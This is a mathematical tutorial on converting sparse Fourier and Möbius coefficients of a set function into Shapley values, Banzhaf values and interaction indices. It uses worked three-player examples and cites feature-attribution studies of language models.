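# Converting recovered Fourier and Möbius coefficients into Shapley values and interaction indices

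## Set functions, their two expansions and the running example

Feature attribution divides a model's output among the parts that produced it, such as the words of a prompt or the attention heads inside a network. Much of it borrows from cooperative game theory, which studies how a group should share what its members earn together. Lloyd Shapley proposed the best-known sharing rule, now called the Shapley value, in the early 1950s. A rival rule from the 1960s is named after John Banzhaf. Both rules score a part by the average change in output when it is added to many possible sets of other parts. Interaction indices extend this idea to sets of parts and score their joint effect.

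Each of these scores is defined as a sum over subsets of the parts. The number of subsets doubles with every added part, so computing the sum directly is feasible only for small problems. However, a model's response to switching parts on and off can often be approximated by a short list of coefficients, and exact formulas then convert those coefficients into the scores.

### Players, coalitions and the value function

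We call the parts players and number them 1 to n. A coalition S is the set of players that are present; people who work with text also call it a mask. The value function f assigns each coalition a number f(S), the model's output when only the players in S are present. This definition is very general, so f(S) can be the prediction of a model that sees only the features in S, or the loss of a model trained only on the data points in S (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026, *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*).

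The first example uses masked words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) considers a film review containing the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The players are the sentence's six words, and the value is the classifier's logit for "positive", which is its raw score before conversion to a probability. To evaluate a coalition, one replaces each absent word with a placeholder token and runs the classifier. Masking "never" alone turns the score from positive to negative. "Never" and "fails" matter as a pair here, but a method that only scores words singly gives each of them positive credit and leaves out the double negative.

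The same set-up also works for components inside a network, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 32 layers of 32 heads each. They took three layers at a time, so n = 96. For each coalition, they set the output of every absent head to zero and scaled up the layer's remaining output to compensate. f(S) was the share of 120 multiple-choice questions on American history that the ablated model answered correctly.

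Defining f includes deciding what "absent" means. Butler and colleagues set absent heads to zero. *Where Grokking Happens* (2026), a study of how small networks change during training, mainly substitutes each component's average activation over the training set. For tabular data, the usual choice is to draw the missing values from a background distribution. Different choices give different value functions, and so different attributions for the same model. The value f(∅) need not be zero, since a classifier that receives only placeholders still outputs some score. Game theorists usually require f(∅) = 0, but *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) drops this condition, and the conversion formulas do not need it either.

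With n players there are 2^n coalitions. For small n, one can evaluate them all. *Where Grokking Happens* does so for eight heads, with 256 coalitions, and *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) does so for ten heads of the small language model GPT-2, with 1,024. The ten-head evaluation took about 21 minutes on a single CPU. Each extra player doubles the work, so at the same pace 20 heads would take about 15 days and 30 heads about 42 years. Butler and colleagues had 96 heads, and one evaluation took them 1.7 seconds on a high-end GPU. At that rate, evaluating all 2^96 coalitions (roughly 8 × 10^28) would take about 4 × 10^21 years, so they evaluated 5,000 random coalitions instead, in about two and a half hours.

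A sample that small can be enough because the value functions of trained models tend to be sparse, meaning that few coefficients differ appreciably from zero. Those few also tend to have low degree, meaning that each belongs to a small set of players. Some recovery algorithms exploit this by fitting decision trees to the sampled coalitions, and others by choosing the masks so that a decoder can locate the large coefficients. The algorithms return a short list of sets, each with its coefficient. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 coefficients were enough in a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. Kang and colleagues' algorithm returned 82 coefficients on average for film reviews of more than a thousand words.

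Every conversion formula starts from such a list, which defines a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for f. The formulas are exact for the surrogate, but the surrogate may not match the model exactly. On those long reviews, it accounted for 71% of the variance in the classifier's output across random masks.

### Two expansions of the same function

The coefficients in the list usually belong to the Fourier expansion, which writes f as a weighted sum of parity functions, one for each set T of players:

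f(S) = Σ_T F(T) · (−1)^|S∩T|

The factor (−1)^|S∩T| equals +1 when an even number of T's members are present and −1 when an odd number are. The weight F(T) is the Fourier coefficient of T, and its degree is |T|, the number of players in T. If all values of f are known, an average recovers each coefficient:

F(T) = 2^(−n) · Σ_S (−1)^|S∩T| · f(S)

F(∅) is the mean of f over all coalitions. For a single player i, F({i}) is the mean output without i minus the mean output with i, divided by two. A player that raises the output on average therefore has a negative coefficient.

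A spectrum, meaning the full set of Fourier coefficients, can be computed for one input's value function. The variables then record which parts of that input are present, so each input needs its own spectrum. *Amortized SHAP Values via Sparse Fourier Function Approximation* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2025) instead uses the spectrum of the model over all inputs. Its variables are the binary features themselves, so the same spectrum can be used for every input.

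Combining coefficients from one paper with formulas from another can give wrong results, because papers differ in how they scale the coefficients and in what S means. Gorji and colleagues put a factor of 1/√(2^n) in front of the sum, which makes their coefficients √(2^n) times as large as F(T). Butler and colleagues use S for the words that are kept, whereas Kang and colleagues first introduce S as the words to mask. Swapping "present" and "absent" replaces |S∩T| with |T| − |S∩T|, which reverses the sign of every odd-degree coefficient and leaves the even-degree ones unchanged.

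The Möbius expansion uses AND functions in place of parities. The AND function of a set R equals 1 when all of R is present and 0 otherwise, and game theorists know it as a unanimity game. In this basis the value of a coalition is just the sum of the weights of all the sets inside it:

f(S) = Σ_{R⊆S} m(R)

Here m(R) is the Möbius coefficient of R, which economists call the Harsanyi dividend. Marichal and Mathonet give the inverse:

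m(R) = Σ_{S⊆R} (−1)^(|R|−|S|) · f(S)

For one player, the Möbius coefficient is f({i}) − f(∅), the effect of adding i to the empty coalition. For a pair, it is f({i,j}) − f({i}) − f({j}) + f(∅), the part of the joint effect that the separate effects do not account for. This makes Möbius coefficients easy to interpret. They are also local, since m(R) depends only on the values of f on the 2^|R| coalitions inside R, while the Fourier coefficient F(T) is an average over all 2^n coalitions.

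Recovery algorithms often work with parities because parity functions are orthogonal, so one Fourier coefficient can be estimated without disturbing the others. AND functions overlap, because whenever players 1, 2 and 3 are all present, so are 1 and 2. Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, explain that this overlap rules out the standard methods of compressed sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They instead recover Möbius coefficients by choosing each query based on earlier answers. Since recovered coefficients may be in either basis, we need a way to convert between them.

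### Converting one list into the other

Both conversions come from multiplying out a product. Write 1[j∈S] for the number that is 1 if player j is present and 0 if not. Each member j of T contributes a factor of −1 to the parity function when present and +1 when absent, which is exactly 1 − 2·1[j∈S]. Hence

(−1)^|S∩T| = Π_{j∈T} (1 − 2·1[j∈S]) = Σ_{R⊆T} (−2)^|R| · 1[R⊆S]

To see the second step, expand the brackets. From each bracket one picks either the 1 or the term −2·1[j∈S]. Let R be the set of players for which one picked the second term. The factors of −2 multiply to (−2)^|R|, and the product of the indicators is 1 exactly when all of R is present, so it is the AND function of R. Substituting this into the Fourier expansion and collecting everything that multiplies the same AND function gives

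m(R) = (−2)^|R| · Σ_{T⊇R} F(T)

The return journey starts from the AND function. A single indicator 1[j∈S] equals one half of 1 − (−1)^(1[j∈S]), so the AND function of R is a product of |R| such halves. Multiplying out again,

1[R⊆S] = 2^(−|R|) · Σ_{T⊆R} (−1)^|T| · (−1)^|S∩T|

and collecting the terms that belong to the same parity function gives

F(T) = (−1)^|T| · Σ_{R⊇T} 2^(−|R|) · m(R)

Fumagalli and colleagues derive both formulas this way. They also conclude that, because each sum runs only over supersets, the Fourier coefficients above degree k are all zero exactly when the Möbius coefficients above degree k are all zero.

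Converting between the two bases may not preserve sparsity. A parity function of degree t expands over 2^t subsets R, each with a nonzero weight, so a single Fourier coefficient of degree t contributes to 2^t Möbius coefficients. The sizes of these contributions grow with the size of the subset, up to 2^t times the original. Similarly, one Möbius coefficient of degree t contributes to 2^t Fourier coefficients, but each contribution is 2^t times smaller than the original. Erginbas and colleagues use this second fact to argue for the Möbius basis, because functions made of a few large ANDs, as many cooperative games are, have many nonzero Fourier coefficients.

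For a whole list, 2^t per coefficient is an upper limit, because two sets in the list may share subsets and contributions to a shared subset can cancel. Marichal and Mathonet's example of a three-person majority vote, where f is 1 if at least two players are present, shows this cancellation. Its Möbius coefficients are 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple. In the Fourier basis, all three pair coefficients vanish, since 1/4 − 2/8 = 0, leaving coefficients for the empty set, the three single players and the triple. The four Möbius coefficients become five Fourier coefficients, compared with the crude limit of eight.

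The conversion goes through every subset of each set in the list and adds the right multiple of the set's coefficient to a running total for that subset. With K coefficients of degree at most d, this takes at most K · 2^d additions, whatever n may be. Because this bound grows linearly in K but exponentially in d, low degree matters more than a short list. For 200 coefficients of degree 5, the bound is 6,400 additions, far less computation than a single run of a language model. But a single coefficient of degree 20 has more than a million subsets, and at degree 40 the conversion is impractical.

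*Spectral Feedback for Test-Time Alignment of Protein Diffusion Models* (2026) uses the same conversion in a different application. It restates Butler and colleagues' method of searching for the coalition that maximises the surrogate. The method converts the Fourier list to Möbius form, which makes the surrogate a polynomial in 0/1 variables, and then maximises that polynomial with an integer-programming solver. The polynomial has at most one term for each set in the list's "downward closure", which consists of the sets in the list and all their subsets. The search stays tractable only when the list is both short and of low degree.

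### A game with three players

A small game makes all of this concrete. Let n = 3, and let there be three nonzero Möbius coefficients:

m({1}) = 2, m({1,2}) = 4, m({1,2,3}) = −8

Player 1 adds 2 to the output whenever it is present. Players 1 and 2 together add a further 4. Player 3 subtracts 8 when both other players are present and otherwise has no effect.

Adding up the coefficients inside each coalition gives the values of f, and the conversion formula gives the Fourier coefficients:

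| Set | Value f | Möbius coefficient m | Fourier coefficient F |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1} | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| {2} | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| {3} | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| {1,3} | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| {2,3} | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| {1,2,3} | −2 | −8 | 1 |

For example, the formula gives F({3}) = −(−8/8) = 1 in the last column, because {1,2,3} is the only set containing player 3 that has a nonzero Möbius coefficient. It gives F({1,2}) = 4/4 − 8/8 = 0 because the terms for {1,2} and {1,2,3} cancel.

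With all three players present, the Möbius expansion gives f = 2 + 4 − 8 = −2. In the Fourier expansion, each odd-degree coefficient then enters with a minus sign and each even-degree coefficient with a plus sign. The four odd-degree coefficients, −1, 0, 1 and 1, sum to 1, and the four even-degree coefficients, 1, 0, −1 and −1, sum to −1, so the Fourier expansion also gives f = −1 − 1 = −2.

The three Möbius coefficients have become six Fourier coefficients, and the two columns differ on which pairs matter. Players 1 and 2 have a Möbius coefficient of 4 and a Fourier coefficient of 0, while players 1 and 3 have a Möbius coefficient of 0 and a nonzero Fourier coefficient. The Möbius coefficient of a pair is its joint effect when no other players are present. The Fourier coefficient reflects the joint effect averaged over the presence and absence of all other players. For players 1 and 2, the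 bonus of 4 without player 3 is offset by a penalty of 4 with player 3. A single coefficient is therefore a poor measure of how much a player or a pair contributes.

### Shapley values, Banzhaf values and efficiency

In game theory, the marginal contribution of player i to a coalition S that does not contain i is f(S∪{i}) − f(S). It depends on S, so the Shapley and Banzhaf values both average it over all such coalitions, differing only in the weights they use.

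For the Shapley value, imagine the players arriving one at a time in random order, all n! orders being equally likely. Player i's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to the players who arrived earlier. Exactly |S|! · (n−|S|−1)! of the orders have the members of S arriving first and i next, which gives

φ_i = Σ_{S∌i} [ |S|! · (n−|S|−1)! / n! ] · [ f(S∪{i}) − f(S) ]

The Banzhaf value gives all 2^(n−1) coalitions of the other players the same weight:

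β_i = 2^(−(n−1)) · Σ_{S∌i} [ f(S∪{i}) − f(S) ]

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) treats the Shapley and Banzhaf values as members of one family, in which a coalition's weight depends only on its size. The practical difference between them grows with n. The Shapley weights give each coalition size from 0 to n−1 the same total weight. The Banzhaf weights correspond to including each other player with probability 1/2, so with 96 attention heads, more than 90% of the weight falls on coalitions of 38 to 57 other heads. A head's Banzhaf value therefore depends little on what the head does when nearly all the others are intact or nearly all are removed.

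The Shapley value is also efficient, meaning that the attributions sum to f(all players) − f(no players). In any single order of arrival, the players' marginal contributions add up to this difference because the intermediate terms cancel, and averaging over orders preserves the sum. Shapley proved that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency and three other conditions. Symmetry requires equal scores for interchangeable players, the dummy condition requires a score of zero for a player that never changes the output, and linearity requires the scores of a sum of two games to equal the sum of their scores. Banzhaf values are also linear. Because of linearity, one can score each parity or AND function separately and add up the results, so a list of coefficients is enough to determine the attributions.

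In the three-player game, a player's marginal contribution has Shapley weight 1/3 when the player joins the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other player, and 1/3 when the player joins both others. The Banzhaf weight is 1/4 in all four cases.

| Player | Joining nobody | Joining one other | Joining both others | Shapley value | Banzhaf value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
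| 1 | 2 | 6 or 2 | −2 | 4/3 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 or 0 | −4 | −2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 or 0 | −8 | −8/3 | −2 |

The Shapley values sum to −2, which is f(all) − f(∅). The Banzhaf values sum to 0.

The column for joining both others holds what an engineer would measure by removing one component at a time from the intact model. Its three numbers sum to −14, although the whole game has a value of only −2, because each includes the full penalty of 8. *Where Grokking Happens* reports a correlation of 0.84 between one-at-a-time ablation scores and exact Shapley values for its eight heads. The two methods rank the heads in a broadly similar way, but the ablation scores do not add up to the change in performance that they are supposed to explain.

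## Shapley and Banzhaf values from the coefficients

Both values are linear, so we only need to work out a player's value for a single AND function and a single parity function.

### From Möbius coefficients

Take the AND function of a set R. A player outside R never changes its value. A player i inside R changes it from 0 to 1, but only on joining a coalition that already contains every other member of R. In a random order of arrival, this happens when i arrives last among the members of R. Each member is equally likely to be last, so the probability is 1/|R|. For the Banzhaf value, each of the other |R| − 1 members is present with probability 1/2, so they are all present with probability 1/2^(|R|−1). Hence

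φ_i = Σ_{R∋i} m(R) / |R|

β_i = Σ_{R∋i} m(R) / 2^(|R|−1)

The Shapley formula, which Fumagalli and colleagues trace to a 1963 paper by John Harsanyi, splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the members of its set. Shapley values are therefore efficient, meaning that they add up to f(all players) − f(∅), which is the sum of the coefficients of all nonempty sets. The Banzhaf formula distributes a total of |R|/2^(|R|−1) times the coefficient of each set R among its members. This is the whole coefficient for a set of one or two players, three quarters of it for three players and about 2% for ten.

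### From Fourier coefficients

For the parity function of a set T, a player outside T again has no effect. When a player i in T joins a coalition that contains j of T's other members, the function changes from (−1)^j to −(−1)^j, so i's marginal contribution is −2 · (−1)^j.

For the Shapley value, we average this over all orders of arrival. Player i is equally likely to come first, second or in any later place among the members of T, so j takes each of the values 0, 1, …, |T|−1 with probability 1/|T|. The average of (−1)^j is therefore

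(1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + …) / |T|, with |T| terms in the bracket.

If |T| is even, the terms cancel in pairs and the average is zero. If |T| is odd, a single +1 is left over and the average is 1/|T|. Multiplying by −2 and by the coefficient F(T), and summing over all sets that contain i, gives

φ_i = −2 · Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} F(T) / |T|

For the Banzhaf value, each of T's other members is present with probability 1/2, independently of the rest. As soon as there is one such member, j is as likely to be odd as even, and the average of (−1)^j is zero. The only set that escapes this is {i} itself, where j is always 0. So the whole sum reduces to one term:

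β_i = −2 · F({i})

The Shapley formula also follows from Shapley's conditions without any counting. The members of T are interchangeable in its parity function, so they must get equal scores. By efficiency, those scores add up to the function's value with everyone present minus its value with nobody present. If |T| is odd, the parity function goes from +1 to −1, so each member gets −2/|T|. If |T| is even, it starts and ends at +1, so each member gets 0.

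In the three-player game, the nonzero Möbius coefficients are m({1}) = 2, m({1,2}) = 4 and m({1,2,3}) = −8. The odd-degree Fourier coefficients are −1, 0 and 1 for the single players and 1 for the triple. Both routes give the values that we found earlier from marginal contributions:

| Player | Shapley, Möbius route | Shapley, Fourier route | Banzhaf, Möbius route | Banzhaf, Fourier route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
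| 1 | 2 + 4/2 − 8/3 = 4/3 | −2(−1 + 1/3) = 4/3 | 2 + 4/2 − 8/4 = 2 | −2(−1) = 2 |
| 2 | 4/2 − 8/3 = −2/3 | −2(0 + 1/3) = −2/3 | 4/2 − 8/4 = 0 | −2(0) = 0 |
| 3 | −8/3 | −2(1 + 1/3) = −8/3 | −8/4 = −2 | −2(1) = −2 |

The game also has Fourier coefficients of −1 for the pairs {1,3} and {2,3}. They appear nowhere in the table.

### Why player 2 gets zero from one rule and not from the other

Player 2 contributes +4 when it joins player 1 alone, −4 when it joins players 1 and 3 together, and nothing otherwise. The Banzhaf value weights the first two cases equally, so they cancel and the result is 0. The Shapley value weights the first by 1/6 and the second by 1/3, so the result is 4/6 − 4/3 = −2/3.

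If every other player is present independently with probability x, player 2's expected marginal contribution is 4x − 8x², because the bonus of 4 requires player 1 and the penalty of 8 requires both players 1 and 3. This is positive for x between 0 and 1/2, zero at 1/2, and negative above that, reaching −4 at x = 1. *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* (Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, 2000) shows that a player's Banzhaf value is this expected contribution at x = 1/2, and the Shapley value is its average over x from 0 to 1. The paper credits the Shapley result to Owen, who introduced the method to game theory in 1972. Player 2's Banzhaf value is zero because its expected contribution changes sign at x = 1/2, while its Shapley value is 4/2 − 8/3, which is −2/3 again.

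The same picture explains the Fourier formulas. For the parity function of a set T, each member's curve is −2(1 − 2x)^(|T|−1). At x = 1/2, 1 − 2x is zero, so only sets with |T| = 1 contribute to the Banzhaf value. When |T| is even, the exponent is odd and the halves of the curve on either side of x = 1/2 cancel, so T contributes nothing to the Shapley value.

A third description of the Banzhaf values uses regression. An additive function is a constant plus a fixed amount for each player present. Marichal and Mathonet recall Hammer and Holzman's result that the Banzhaf values are the slopes of the additive function closest to f in least squares, with all coalitions weighted equally. Parity functions are orthogonal under equal weights, so we can find this function just by deleting every Fourier coefficient above degree 1. In the example, this leaves 1 + 2x_1 − 2x_3, where x_i is 1 if player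 i is present and 0 if not. The fit equals 1 both with nobody present and with everyone present, although the game goes from 0 to −2.

The Shapley values are the slopes of a different additive fit, which must agree with f on the empty and the full coalition. A 1988 theorem by Charnes and colleagues gives each coalition of size s the weight 1/(s(n−s)·C(n,s)) in this fit, where C(n,s) is the number of coalitions of that size. An individual coalition with very few or very many players therefore counts far more than one of medium size. Parity functions are generally not orthogonal under these conditions, so odd-degree coefficients above degree 1 also affect the slopes.

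### The even part of the game and what it contains

The cancellation does not depend on Fourier analysis. Any value function splits into an even part, which is the same for a coalition and its complement, and an odd part, which changes sign between them:

f_even(S) = ( f(S) + f(complement of S) ) / 2

f_odd(S) = ( f(S) − f(complement of S) ) / 2

The even part always has a Shapley value of zero. If player i joins coalition S in one order of arrival, then in the reverse order it joins the players who originally came after it. For an even function, its contributions in the two orders are negatives of each other, so they cancel. Fumagalli and colleagues prove the same result by pairing each coalition with its complement and showing that the two have opposite weights in the Shapley formula. The argument also works for the Banzhaf value.

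A parity function is even when |T| is even and odd when |T| is odd, so the even-degree coefficients make up f_even and the odd-degree ones make up f_odd. Shapley values depend only on the odd-degree coefficients. Some estimators exploit this by querying each coalition together with its complement.

The even part can account for a large share of a game's variance. The squares of all Fourier coefficients except F(∅) add up to the variance of f over all coalitions (Grabisch 2015, *Bases and transforms of set functions*). In the three-player game that variance is 5, and the two pair coefficients contribute 2, so 40% of the variance has no effect on any Shapley value. The Banzhaf values also leave out the triple coefficient, so they depend on coefficients that contribute only 40% of the variance.

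A two-player game can consist entirely of its even part. Let f be the exclusive or (XOR) of the two players, which is 1 when exactly one of them is present and 0 otherwise. Its only nonzero Fourier coefficients are F(∅) = 1/2 and F({1,2}) = −1/2. Both degree-1 coefficients are zero, so both players have Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero. The Möbius coefficients give the same result, since each player's value is its own coefficient, 1, plus half of m({1,2}) = −2.

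A player with no influence also scores zero. Under the 1957 voting rules of the European Economic Community, described in *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (Bennett, De and colleagues, 2020), a decision needed 12 of 17 votes. Luxembourg had one vote and the other five members had four or two each. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so they could never reach exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never make a difference. The XOR players together determine the output completely, but they score zero too, so Shapley and Banzhaf values can't distinguish them from a player with no power.

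Adding a third player to the XOR raises each player's Shapley value from zero to 1/3. Here f is 1 when an odd number of the three players are present, and F({1,2,3}) = −1/2. With four players, the Shapley values are zero again. The Banzhaf values are zero with two, three or four players. In the film review with "never fails", the Fourier coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails" likewise adds nothing to the Shapley value of either word, however large it is, but interaction indices keep this information.

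Some functions that are not even also have zero Shapley values. Grabisch works out all the three-player games with zero Shapley values, which form a family with five free parameters. The even functions account for four of these parameters. The fifth scales an odd function that is 1 for every single player, −1 for every pair, and 0 for the empty and full coalitions. This function's Shapley values are all zero, but its Banzhaf values are all −1/2. In general, n Shapley values cannot determine a game with 2^n coalition values, so many different games share the same attributions.

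### What the calculation costs

Suppose the list has K coefficients of degree at most d. To get every player's Shapley value, one goes through the list once, skips the even-degree sets, and for each odd-degree set T adds −2F(T)/|T| to the running total of each member. This takes at most K · d additions, and the Möbius formula has the same bound. Fumagalli and colleagues give a looser bound for this step, the number of coefficients times the number of players. The Banzhaf values take even less computation with Fourier coefficients, since each is the player's degree-1 coefficient multiplied by −2.

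Converting the list to Möbius form first takes longer. For 200 coefficients of degree 5, the direct route needs at most 1,000 additions instead of 6,400, a negligible difference. The difference matters a great deal at high degree, because a single coefficient of degree 41 contributes to 41 Shapley values but expands into more than two trillion AND functions. The implementation of ProxySPEX in the Python library shapiq still converts the Fourier coefficients to Möbius form, then computes whichever index the user has asked for. This allows the same code to compute many indices, but it makes Shapley values slower to compute than necessary.

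### Signs and factors

The factor −2 is easy to omit. Kang and colleagues derive it in an appendix, but a summary table in the first preprint of their paper leaves it out and gives the Shapley value as the sum of F(T)/|T| over odd sets. In the three-player game, that formula gives −2/3, 1/3 and 4/3. Each value has the wrong sign and half the correct magnitude, so the most harmful player appears to be the most helpful.

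Signs can also flip because of how people code presence. The parity functions in this reference are products of numbers that are −1 for a present player and +1 for an absent one. Many authors do the opposite and code presence as +1. Grabisch calls the resulting products Walsh functions, and shows that their coefficients W(T) are related to the Fourier coefficients by W(T) = (−1)^|T| · F(T). As with masks that list the absent players, only the odd-degree coefficients change sign, but those are the ones that matter here. With Walsh coefficients the formulas become

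φ_i = 2 · Σ_{T∋i, |T| odd} W(T) / |T| and β_i = 2 · W({i})

Papers on voting often also code the outcome as ±1, which adds another factor of 2. Bennett and colleagues write that the Banzhaf indices are the degree-1 Fourier coefficients, with no factor. Their example has three voters with 49, 49 and 2 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. Any two voters can pass it and no single voter can, so all three have equal power. If the outcome is coded as 0 or 1, each voter has F({i}) = −1/4 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2. Coding presence as +1 changes the coefficient to +1/4, and coding the outcome as ±1 doubles it to 1/2, which is the Banzhaf value of the original 0/1 game. For the same reason, the Shapley values in *The Inverse Shapley Value Problem* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2018) are twice the usual ones.

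Two quick tests catch most of these mistakes. In a one-player game with f(∅) = 0 and f({1}) = 1, the player's Shapley and Banzhaf values must both be 1. In larger games, the Shapley values must sum to the surrogate's value on the full set of players minus its value on the empty set (efficiency), but this test does not apply to Banzhaf values.

### Where the formulas come from

Grabisch and colleagues published a version of the parity cancellation in 2000, before its use in machine learning. Their formula computes Shapley values from Banzhaf interaction indices, and it multiplies the index of a set T of t players by ((1/2)^t − (−1/2)^t)/t, which is zero when t is even. Grabisch states in the 2015 survey that the Banzhaf interaction index of T equals (−2)^t · F(T). Substituting this gives exactly the odd-degree formula, although the 2000 paper does not mention Fourier coefficients.

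In work first presented in 2012, De and colleagues developed a different Fourier construction for designing voting schemes with prescribed Shapley values. For Banzhaf values, the problem involves degree-1 coefficients under the uniform distribution over coalitions, and they looked for a distribution that would play the same role for Shapley values. Their distribution excludes the empty and full coalitions. It picks a size k with probability proportional to 1/k + 1/(n−k), then picks a coalition of that size at random. Each coalition's probability is therefore proportional to its weight in the regression of Charnes and colleagues.

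Under this distribution, a player's Shapley value depends only on f(all players) − f(∅) and on how strongly the output correlates with each player's presence, so no higher-degree terms are needed. But the players' presences are no longer independent, so the paper constructs a new orthonormal basis of additive functions. Its "Fourier coefficients" belong to that basis, and putting them into the formulas above would give wrong answers. Bennett and colleagues later used the same distribution to reconstruct voting schemes when only some of the voters' Shapley values are known.

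Fumagalli and colleagues cite Wendler's 2023 doctoral thesis at ETH Zurich for the formula in terms of ordinary Fourier coefficients, along with three 2025 papers by Kang and colleagues, Gorji and colleagues, and Zhou and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues use the cancellation to design a fixed set of coalitions to query, and the size of this set grows with the square of the number of players.

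## Interaction indices from the coefficients

In the two-player exclusive or, both players have Shapley and Banzhaf values of zero, although they alone determine the output. Interaction indices address this by scoring sets of players as well as single players. Five such indices are widely used. They can give the same pair quite different scores, sometimes with opposite signs, and the reasons are easiest to see when we write all five in terms of the same coefficients.

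### The joint effect of a set

Take two players i and j and a coalition C of other players. The joint effect of the pair in the presence of C is

Δ_{ij} f(C) = f(C∪{i,j}) − f(C∪{i}) − f(C∪{j}) + f(C)

This is j's marginal contribution when i is present, minus j's marginal contribution when i is absent. If it is positive, the two players are complements and each makes the other more useful. If it is negative, they are substitutes or get in each other's way. For a larger set S, the same alternating sum runs over all subsets of S:

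Δ_S f(C) = Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · f(C∪L)

When S is a single player, this is the ordinary marginal contribution. When C is empty, it is the Möbius coefficient m(S).

In the three-player game, where m({1}) = 2, m({1,2}) = 4 and m({1,2,3}) = −8, players 1 and 2 have a joint effect of 4 if player 3 is absent and −4 if player 3 is present. For each of the other two pairs, the joint effect is 0 when the remaining player is absent and −8 when that player is present. An interaction index reduces the two values for each pair of players to a single number.

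### One curve for each set

The presence-probability curves of single players extend to sets of players. Let I_p(S) be the expected joint effect of S when every player outside S is present independently with probability p. Because I_p is linear, we again only need to compute it for one AND function and one parity function.

For the AND function of a set T, the joint effect of S is zero if S has a member outside T, because that player never changes anything. If S lies inside T, the joint effect is 1 when the rest of T is present and 0 otherwise. The rest of T has |T|−|S| members, so they are all present with probability p^(|T|−|S|), and

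I_p(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} p^(|T|−|S|) · m(T)

The parity function of T has one factor for each member, −1 if present and +1 if absent. Taking the joint effect of S replaces the factor of each member of S with the difference between its two values, −1 − 1 = −2. Every other member of T keeps its factor, which has an expected value of (1−p) − p = 1−2p. Because the players are independent, the expected values multiply:

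I_p(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ_{T⊇S} (1−2p)^(|T|−|S|) · F(T)

The two formulas describe the same curve in p. At p = 0 both give m(S), and the second becomes the earlier rule for converting Fourier coefficients to Möbius coefficients. In the three-player game, the curve for players 1 and 2 is 4 − 8p, and the curve for each of the other pairs is −8p. The triple's curve is constant at −8 because there are no players outside the triple.

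Marichal and Mathonet study a more general version, in which each player has its own probability, and illustrate it with the three-person majority vote. The interaction curve for two of the voters is 1 − 2p, where p is the probability that the third voter is present. The two need each other to win when the third is probably absent, but become substitutes when the third is probably present, because either one is then enough.

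### The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices

The Banzhaf interaction index is the average joint effect of S over all coalitions of the other players, equally weighted. That is the same as p = 1/2. There 1−2p is zero, so every term with T larger than S drops out of the Fourier formula:

I_B(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / 2^(|T|−|S|) = (−2)^|S| · F(S)

Each recovered Fourier coefficient equals the Banzhaf interaction of its set, up to a factor. Any set without a recovered coefficient has a Banzhaf interaction of exactly zero in the surrogate.

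The factor makes it risky to compare Banzhaf interactions between sets of different sizes. In the three-player game, the triple has a Banzhaf interaction of −8 and the pair {1,3} has −4, yet their Fourier coefficients are 1 and −1, and each accounts for one fifth of the game's variance. Marichal and Mathonet define a normalised index for such comparisons. At p = 1/2, it divides the Banzhaf interaction by 2^|S| times the standard deviation of f, which gives a correlation between −1 and 1. The square of this correlation is S's share of the variance.

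The Shapley interaction index gives equal total weight to every coalition size, and equal weight to all coalitions of the same size:

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{C⊆N∖S} [ |C|! · (n−|S|−|C|)! / (n−|S|+1)! ] · Δ_S f(C)

where N is the set of all players. One can also picture the members of S fused into a single player, who arrives in random order with everyone else. The joint effect is then measured against whoever came earlier. If all arrival times are uniform between 0 and 1 and the fused player arrives at time p, each other player is already there with probability p. The index is therefore the average of the curve I_p(S) over p from 0 to 1.

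To get the Möbius formula, integrate p^(|T|−|S|), which gives 1/(|T|−|S|+1). To get the Fourier formula, integrate (1−2p)^(|T|−|S|). If the exponent is odd, the two halves of the curve cancel. If it is even, the integral is again 1/(|T|−|S|+1). Hence

I_Sh(S) = Σ_{T⊇S} m(T) / (|T|−|S|+1)

I_Sh(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ F(T) / (|T|−|S|+1), over the sets T⊇S for which |T|−|S| is even

With |S| = 1, this is the odd-degree formula for Shapley values. For a pair, only even-degree coefficients count. The estimator of Fumagalli and colleagues fits only the odd part of the value function, so its surrogate gives every pair a Shapley interaction of zero.

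The two indices agree on all pairs in the three-player game because the only larger set has one more player than a pair, so its coefficient contributes to neither index. They first differ with four players. A parity function on all four, with coefficient F, gives each pair a Banzhaf interaction of 0 and a Shapley interaction of 4F/3.

Marichal and Mathonet also distinguish the Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices by treating the probability that a player is present as unknown. Averaging over all possible probabilities gives the Banzhaf interaction index if each player has its own probability, and the Shapley interaction index if all players share one. In a text, the shared probability would correspond to a masking rate that varies from one trial to the next.

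The integral is also useful for computation. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, evaluate I_p(S) at a few fixed values of p and take a weighted sum, which works because I_p(S) is a polynomial in p. For decision trees, they found that eight values were enough to reach the limit of single-precision arithmetic. If the coefficient list has degree at most 5, I_p(S) for a pair has degree at most 3, so two well-chosen values of p would give the exact integral, although the closed formula makes this evaluation unnecessary.

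### What the scores add up to

The Shapley interactions of single players are their Shapley values, which already sum to f(all players) − f(∅). Any nonzero total from larger sets therefore violates efficiency. In the three-player game, the output changes by −2 and the single players sum to −2, but the pairs add −8 and the triple adds −8.

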